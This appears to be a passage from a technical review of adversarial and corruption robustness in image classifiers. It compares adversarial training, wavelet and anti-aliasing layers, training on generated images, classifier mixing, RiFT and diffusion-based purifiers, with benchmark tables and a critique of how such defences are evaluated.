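A more recent experiment found a weaker link between adversarial robustness and robustness to image corruption. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) narrowed a layer in vision transformers and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy on corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% and clean accuracy also fell, while adversarial robustness stayed low. This is weak evidence against Ford and colleagues' formula, because adversarial robustness was already low in the widest network and had little room to fall.

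### Better in noise, worse in fog

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on some corruptions. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe contrast change and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) explains this by frequency. Noise adds a lot of fine, high-frequency detail, while fog and contrast mainly change the broad, low-frequency parts of a picture. A network trained on noise or attacks learns to ignore fine detail and rely on broad shapes, so it loses more accuracy when those shapes change.

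They compared wide residual networks on 15 corruptions, with the ordinary network as the reference for mCE:

| Training or filter | Clean | Shot noise | Glass blur | Fog | Contrast | Average, corrupted | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 56.8% | 90.0% | 82.3% | 77.3% | 100 |
| Gaussian noise in training | 93.7% | 92.3% | 80.5% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 82.9% | 98 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 82.8% | 80.2% | 72.6% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 108 |
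| Low-pass filter on the image | 92.4% | 74.5% | 87.7% | 81.9% | 69.2% | 83.0% | 89 |
| AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 86.1% | 64 |

Adversarial training raises average accuracy by 3.7 points but has a worse mCE than ordinary training. The ordinary network makes few errors in fog or on brightened images, and adversarial training multiplies those errors by more than 2.5. Without these two corruptions, the mCE of adversarial training would be 84.

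The low-pass filter involves no adversarial training, but its results follow a similar pattern. It helps with noise and blur, but lowers accuracy by eight points in fog, 13 on contrast and almost four on clean images. A module that blurs feature maps, as FPCM does, could have the same side effect.

More direct tests support the explanation. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the network trained on noise or the one trained on attacks. It did much worse than both when the noise was at high frequencies.

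This explanation has limits. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog dropped from 74.3% to 46.3%. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) later found in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its data, training method and architecture. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of transformed images, also shows that a network can become more accurate on noise without losing accuracy on fog. Even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations to keep the test fair, it beat ordinary training on clean images and on all but one corruption.

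### Filtering when the feature map shrinks

Networks repeatedly halve the size of their feature maps, and a careless method can turn fine detail into false broad patterns, which is called aliasing. For example, if a row of activations alternates 1, −1, 1, −1, keeping every second value gives 1, 1, which looks like a constant signal. Anti-aliased networks blur the row first, with weights from Pascal's triangle, such as 1, 2, 1 divided by 4. This reduces the alternating pattern to zero before the network discards any values. The method was meant to make networks less sensitive to small shifts of the picture, but it also improved clean accuracy and robustness to noise.

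Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *WaveCNet*, use a wavelet transform instead. It splits the feature map into one low-frequency part and three high-frequency parts, each half as wide and half as high as the original. The network keeps the low-frequency part and drops the rest. In the simplest version, the Haar wavelet, the low-frequency value for a 2-by-2 block of activations a, b, c and d is

(a + b + c + d) / 2

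which is just twice their average. The filter has no parameters to learn. Li, Shen and colleagues trained the networks on clean ImageNet pictures and tested them on the three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C. With one smooth wavelet, called Cohen(2,2), the results were:

| Network | Clean, without → with wavelet | Noise mCE, without → with wavelet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% → 71.62% | 88.97 → 80.38 |
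| ResNet-34 | 73.30% → 74.33% | 83.10 → 77.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% → 76.41% | 81.31 → 76.87 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% → 78.34% | 75.28 → 65.06 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.65% → 75.36% | 82.29 → 76.97 |
| VGG16 | 73.37% → 74.31% | 87.62 → 87.79 |

Clean accuracy rises in every row, and noise does less harm to every network except VGG16. Filtering the image with wavelets before passing it to an unmodified ResNet-18 lowered the noise mCE by only 1.2 points, so the filter worked much better inside the network.

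The low-pass filter may explain less of the improvement on noise than it seems to. In one comparison, Li, Shen and colleagues averaged all four wavelet parts instead of keeping only the first. With standard Haar filters, the high-frequency terms cancel all but one activation in each block, so this version keeps every second value in each direction. That should cause aliasing, yet its noise mCE was 83.17, compared with 80.91 for the proper Haar filter and 88.97 for the original ResNet-18. About 5.8 points of the 8.1-point improvement therefore came without low-pass filtering. Some of that may come from removing max-pooling, which keeps the largest value and so favours upward noise. The filter matters more for clean accuracy, which was 70.06% without it and 71.47% with it.

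These tests leave out fog, contrast and the other corruptions where a low-pass filter might do harm. Li, Shen and colleagues also tried six adversarial attacks and report that the wavelet layers improved robustness. But Yin and colleagues found that an ordinary network makes errors when an image is perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker can use the frequencies that the filter lets through.

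### Keeping the channels that corruption disturbs least

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, change the network during training and add nothing to it in use. They measure how strongly a corruption h disturbs each feature z, compared with how much it changes the image x:

D = ‖z(x) − z(h(x))‖ / ‖x − h(x)‖

In a ResNet-18, stable features became rarer in deeper layers. When the researchers kept only the more stable half of the channels in the first stage, corruption lowered accuracy less than when they kept the other half.

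Between training epochs, the method compares a layer's current filters with a stored set and keeps the set with the better score. It then usually replaces the less stable half with altered copies of the remaining filters, made by shuffling their channels and flipping or transposing their weights. The score is meant to balance stability against usefulness for telling classes apart, but the term for usefulness just grows as training goes on, so it favours newer filters without measuring whether they separate the classes.

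On ImageNet, Suppress and Diversify lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 72.4 and its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. For ConvNeXt-base, mCE fell from 53.6 to 50.7 and clean accuracy from 84.0% to 82.9%. VGG19 improved on both measures. A better architecture can help more than the method does. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, ResNeXt-50 had an mCE of 68.2 and a clean error rate one point lower than ResNet-50's. The main results for Suppress and Diversify involve no attacks, so they don't show whether channels that are stable in fog are also stable under attack.

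Other methods try to repair the damage. *AR2* (2025) trains a network to attend to the same parts of a picture whether or not the picture is corrupted. Khan and Krawczyk's purifier comes closer to mapping damaged features directly to clean ones, but their main tests measure defence against attack.

### Attack defences on corrupted images

In 2019 Ford and colleagues urged researchers to test every new defence on common corruptions, but the main comparisons of CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3 cover only clean and attacked images. These modules probably share the strengths and weaknesses of the adversarial training used with them.

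The closest result is for a training method rather than a filter. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) combines adversarial training with learned class prototypes. The method's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C averaged 0.57 points higher than with adversarial training alone, and was higher at every severity level.

A defence can also fail against attackers and still help with ordinary disturbances. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, which other researchers had already broken, on image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame. A network fine-tuned with it changed its answer 41% less often, which is a measure of stability rather than accuracy.

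### Attacks that blur, cover or distort

An attacker can alter an image in ways other than adding small changes to its pixel values. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit, though a person would hardly notice. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three such attacks: a 5-by-5 blur whose weights the attacker adjusts, a 7-by-7 patch in the middle of the picture, and a distortion that shifts pixels by up to three places.

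NAPPure works on the picture, before classification. It assumes that the received image x_adv is the result of applying a known kind of change f, with unknown settings ε, to a clean image x. It then searches for the x and ε that minimise

‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁ φ(ε) + λ₂ ‖x_adv − f(x, ε)‖²

D is the denoiser of a diffusion model, a network trained to generate realistic pictures, so the first term is small when x looks like a real photograph. The second term penalises extreme settings, and the third ensures that x and ε together reproduce the received image. The search starts from the received image and usually takes 500 steps.

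Nan and colleagues compared it on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and with two older cleaning methods based on diffusion models, LM and DiffPure:

| Defence | Clean | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Additive, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 9.6% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training on the same attack | 74.2–87.3% | 20.1% | 76.4% | 14.3% | 35.4% |
| LM | 85.0% | 60.2% | 36.1% | 13.1% | 70.1% |
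| DiffPure | 89.3% | 59.4% | 69.7% | 23.1% | 79.1% |
| NAPPure, told the kind of attack | 84.4–91.9% | 66.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| NAPPure, not told | 87.3% | 60.5% | 76.4% | 25.4% | 76.6% |

LM keeps 70.1% accuracy under additive attack but only 13.1% under distortion. Training directly on distorted images worked little better, at 14.3%. A refinement module trained only on small additive changes could fail in the same way.

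NAPPure's advantage under distortion depends heavily on having information about the type of attack in advance. Without that information, it is only 2.3 points ahead of DiffPure, which is about the size of the sampling error with 512 test images. The version set up for distortion also has clean accuracy 12 points lower than that of the undefended network.

NAPPure's high scores are less certain than the low scores in the table, because Nan and colleagues used only APGD with the cross-entropy loss. NAPPure's long search and the fresh random noise it adds at each step may keep that attack from getting useful gradients.

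## Do other methods give up less clean accuracy?

Yes, adversarial training on more images raises clean and robust accuracy together, which the modules did in only 15 of Gonçalves and colleagues' 126 comparisons. It also produces much larger gains. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a close variant of ResNet-18 trained with 100 million generated images. This model has 87.35% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 58.50% under attack. A ResNet-18 with A3, the best module in Gonçalves and colleagues' comparison, scored 84.37% and 47.28%.

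### Training on generated images

Adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones, so more images should help. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model trained on them can generate millions more. These don't count as extra data on RobustBench. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used four generated images for every real one.

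Researchers have trained the same type of network, WideResNet-70-16, with different amounts of generated data:

| Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million | 88.74% | 66.11% |
| 50 million, from a better generator (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The quality of generated images seems to matter more than their number. Increasing the number from 1 million to 100 million added only 0.2 points of clean accuracy, while using a better generator added 4.5 points with half as many images. The training settings also differed, so the data may not account for the whole improvement.

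Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained the same vision transformer repeatedly, changing only the share of generated images in the training data. With real images alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The real-image figures are unusually low, probably because the network was trained on the same 50,000 images for 1,000 epochs without early stopping, so the gain over a well-tuned baseline would be smaller.

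Extra data also weakened the trade-off in TRADES. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-18, a heavier penalty reduced clean accuracy and improved robustness. But with 50 million generated images, raising the penalty weight from 2 to 6 lowered both the transformer's clean accuracy, from 95.21% to 93.07%, and its AutoAttack accuracy, from 71.22% to 70.69%. This fits Raghunathan and colleagues' view that limited data causes part of the loss of clean accuracy.

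### Larger models and longer training

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, increased the amount of data, the network size and the training time. They used 300 million higher-quality generated images, a somewhat larger network and 10,000 epochs instead of 2,000, according to Wu, Song and colleagues. Their WideResNet-94-16 reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

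Wu, Song and colleagues changed the architecture instead. A vision transformer usually needs more data than a convolutional network, and the generated images supply it. They kept close to Wang, Pang and colleagues' setup and used the same 50 million images:

| Network | Parameters | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 million | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
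| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 million | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The smaller transformer beats the convolutional network on both measures with about a third of the parameters and 56% of the computation per image. Five times as much training then adds more than the larger model does. (One table in the paper gives the last figure as 74.94%.)

Training at this scale takes a lot of computing power. Wu, Song and colleagues trained ViT-L/2 on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI processors, at 3.18 steps a second with 1,024 images per step. If an epoch means 50,000 images, 10,000 epochs take about 43 hours at that rate.

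The robust ViT-L/2 scores higher on clean images than an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which reaches 94.78%, but the WideResNet is much smaller and was trained without generated images. The results therefore don't show that robustness no longer reduces clean accuracy. A fair comparison would use a ViT-L/2 trained on the same images without attacks, and the paper doesn't include one.

### The leaderboard in May 2026

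On 22 May 2026, the tables published with the RobustBench software had these leaders. The robust figure is the lowest that any accepted attack has produced, which is usually the AutoAttack result:

| Data and budget | Leading entry | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (Wang, Pang and colleagues) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
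| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L (*MIMIR*) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

These tables can lag behind the RobustBench website, but the site had the same CIFAR-10 leader on 2 April. The May tables don't include the transformers from Wu, Song and colleagues, so the transformers' higher scores come from the researchers' own tests.

On ImageNet, a second Swin-L has 78.92% clean accuracy and 59.56% robust accuracy. It and the leader, both large transformers, score too closely to rank meaningfully. With a ResNet-50, adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy from 76.52% to 64.02% and gives only 34.96% robust accuracy.

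The RobustBench leaderboard also includes the BPDA result missing from the MeanSparse paper. With the filter added, the CIFAR-10 leader has 73.10% accuracy under APGD combined with BPDA, which is lower than without the filter. On CIFAR-100, the filtered network has 42.25% accuracy under the same kind of attack, also lower than the unfiltered one. The filter's apparent gains under AutoAttack therefore came from blocked gradients.

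### Mixing an ordinary classifier with a robust one

Adaptive smoothing leaves the robust classifier as it is and combines its answer with that of an ordinary one. Bai, Anderson and colleagues introduced it in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2024). If g(x) holds the ordinary classifier's class probabilities and h(x) the robust one's, the mixture is

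p(x) = (1 − α(x)) · g(x) + α(x) · h(x)

A small mixing network computes a value of α between 0 and 1 for each image. Ideally, α is low for clean images, where the ordinary classifier is more accurate, and high for attacked ones.

Even a fixed α can work well. Suppose α is 0.8 and the image shows a cat. On the clean image, the robust classifier wrongly gives dog 0.50 and cat 0.40, but the ordinary one gives cat 0.95 and dog 0.05. The mixture gives cat 0.51 and dog 0.41, which corrects the mistake. Now suppose an attack makes the ordinary classifier give dog a probability of 1, while the robust one still gives cat 0.60 and dog 0.30. The mixture gives cat 0.48 and dog 0.44, so the answer is still right.

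The ordinary classifier can shift the balance between two classes by at most 1 − α, so the mixture is safe whenever the robust classifier's lead under attack exceeds (1 − α)/α, which is 0.25 here. The method depends on the robust classifier having a clear lead when it is right and a narrow one when it is wrong.

On CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues list these results. The robust half of each mixture is a WideResNet-70-16, apparently the one in the first row:

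| Classifier | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Robust network alone | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| *MixedNUTS* | 83.08% | 41.80% |

Adaptive smoothing gains ten points of clean accuracy but loses four points of robustness. The later *MixedNUTS* (2024) drops the mixing network and rescales the robust classifier's scores to widen the margin between the top class and the others when the prediction is correct. It gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robustness. On ImageNet, its accuracy is 81.48% on clean images and 58.50% under attack. It is more accurate on clean images than the leading robust networks, but about one point less robust.

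The clean gain depends on the quality of the ordinary classifier, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy adversarial training removed. Both methods also need to run two large networks on every image. Adaptive smoothing gives an attacker another target, the mixing network, because an attacked image that it misclassifies as clean gets a low α.

### Retuning the layer that matters least

RiFT recovers some clean accuracy without adding anything to the network. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, start from an adversarially trained network and measure how much its robustness depends on each layer. For layer i, with weights θᵢ, they compute

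criticality = max over Δ of [ L_adv(θ + Δ) − L_adv(θ) ],  with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε‖θᵢ‖

L_adv is the loss on attacked images, and Δ may change only layer i. A low value means even the worst small change to the layer barely reduces robustness. The researchers retrain the least critical layer on clean images and freeze the rest. They then move the retrained layer's weights from the old values towards the new ones, and stop before robustness falls by more than a small tolerance.

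In Gonçalves and colleagues' comparison, RiFT raised average clean accuracy while all seven modules lowered it, though A3 and EMFF improved robustness more than RiFT did. RiFT also needs little compute, since it retrains only one layer and generates no attacks, and the finished network runs as fast as before.

### Cleaning the picture with a generative model

Diffusion-based purification cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It adds random noise to mask the attack, then removes the noise step by step with a diffusion model. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much can turn the image into one of a different class.

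NADD tries to allow more noise by pulling the picture back towards the original. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, choose a target at a small random distance from the received picture. At each step they compute

next picture = (1 − w) · (denoised picture) + w · (target)

where the weight w falls slowly as the noise decreases. The target must not be too close to the received picture, which may contain the attack. For the same reason, the pull stops before the last steps. Without that stop, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to zero.

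The pull is very strong with the published settings. At a tenth of the maximum noise level, w is 0.1^0.03, or about 0.93, so a single step removes most of the noise added at the start. High noise may therefore contribute less to NADD (Noise-Amplified Diffusion Defense) than the name suggests.

On ImageNet, NADD with a ResNet-50 classifier has 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. Nguyen and colleagues call this a record for both purification and adversarial training, but they compare it only with older adversarially trained networks. The leaderboard's best accuracy under attack is 59.68%, from a much larger network. NADD takes 1.08 seconds to clean one image on an Nvidia H100, about a quarter of the time DiffPure takes.

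Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, use a model that hides some patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the others. Attacks disturb the relationships between patches, so the reconstruction gets worse. The defence runs a kind of PGD in reverse, changing the pixels in small steps to lower the reconstruction error:

x ← x − λ · sign(∇ₓ L_rec(x))

L_rec is the reconstruction error, λ is the step size, and a limit keeps the total change small. The best version uses a diffusion model for the reconstruction and fine-tunes it with the classifier's loss. It has 93.11% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.13% under a 200-step PGD attack that averages 20 random draws at each step. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-101 and a budget of 4/255, it has 79.52% clean accuracy and 36.87% under attack.

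Dou and colleagues report running times of 29.73 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 62.52 seconds on ImageNet, with 32 pictures per batch on an Nvidia A40. If these are times per batch, an ImageNet picture takes about two seconds. The A40 is slower than the H100, so these times don't show that NADD is the faster method.

### Why purifiers are hard to test

The measured robustness of a purifier depends heavily on the attack, and AutoAttack isn't the strongest one. These are results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier:

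| Defence | BPDA with averaging | AutoAttack | PGD with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 63.06% | 46.84% |
| NADD | 85.24% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| AMRM-Pure, best version | 85.41% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| Adversarial training with generated images | – | 63.38% | 66.01% |

AutoAttack gives the lower figure for the adversarially trained network, as it should, but PGD with averaging (EOT) lowers the purifiers' accuracy by 12 to 16 points more than AutoAttack does. The last column shows that AMRM-Pure's 75.83%, which would top the leaderboard, is far too high. Dou and colleagues themselves say that AutoAttack tends to overestimate such defences because it can't follow their gradients properly.

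NADD's robust accuracy on ImageNet was measured only with AutoAttack. If PGD with averaging lowered it by as much as it did on CIFAR-10, it would be about 33%, slightly below the 34.96% of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. NADD's clean accuracy would still be 12 points higher.

A proper attack has to compute gradients through every cleaning step, which takes a lot of memory. Some earlier tests used approximate gradients, which led them to overstate robustness. The attack must also average over the random noise, so 20 PGD steps with 20 noise draws each require 400 runs of the purifier per picture. At NADD's speed, that takes over seven minutes per picture and 61 hours for 512 pictures, not counting the gradient computation.

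Both papers therefore measure robustness on only 512 images. The sampling error on NADD's 44.23% is about 2.2 points, as large as its lead over the previous best purifier. Black-box attacks are no substitute, because Square Attack had no measurable effect on AMRM-Pure, which scored 93.27% under it, slightly more than on clean images. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop, which rules out both methods.

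### Accuracy and cost side by side

The table uses CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except that the RiFT row gives average changes over 18 settings on three data sets:

| Method | Clean | Under attack | Training cost | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 on ResNet-18 | 84.37% | 47.28% (AutoAttack) | Adversarial training, 100 epochs | 0.4% more than the plain network |
| Generated images, ResNet-18 variant | 87.35% | 58.50% (best known attack) | Adversarial training with 100 million generated images | No addition |
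| Generated images, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% (AutoAttack) | 50 million generated images, 2,000 epochs | A network of 267 million parameters |
| Generated images, ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% (AutoAttack) | 50 million generated images, 10,000 epochs | A network of 302 million parameters |
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% (best known attack) | Two classifiers and a small mixing network | Two large networks |
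| RiFT | +1.1 points | +0.6 points (AutoAttack) | Retraining one layer on clean images | No addition |
| NADD | 90.22% | 59.52% (PGD with averaging) | A diffusion model, no adversarial training | Many denoising steps per image |
| AMRM-Pure | 93.11% | 62.13% (PGD with averaging) | A fine-tuned generative model | Many gradient steps per image |

The purifiers' robust accuracy figures can't be ranked against the AutoAttack figures, because the attacks differ and the purifiers were tested on only 512 images. The table also doesn't isolate the effect of each method, since a WideResNet-70-16 has about 24 times as many parameters as a ResNet-18. The first two rows come closest to a fair comparison between adding a module and using more data.

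A module could in principle be combined with any of the alternatives. It could be added to a network trained on generated images or to the robust network in a mixture. RiFT could retune a network that contains a module, and a purifier could clean images before they enter that network. But the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, because part of CIFS's improvement came from reducing overfitting, which more data also does.

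Only add-on filters have been tested this way. MeanSparse lost its advantage on the leading networks once the attack accounted for the filter. The adapter from Wu, Guo and colleagues raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a network trained with generated images but lowered its PGD accuracy.
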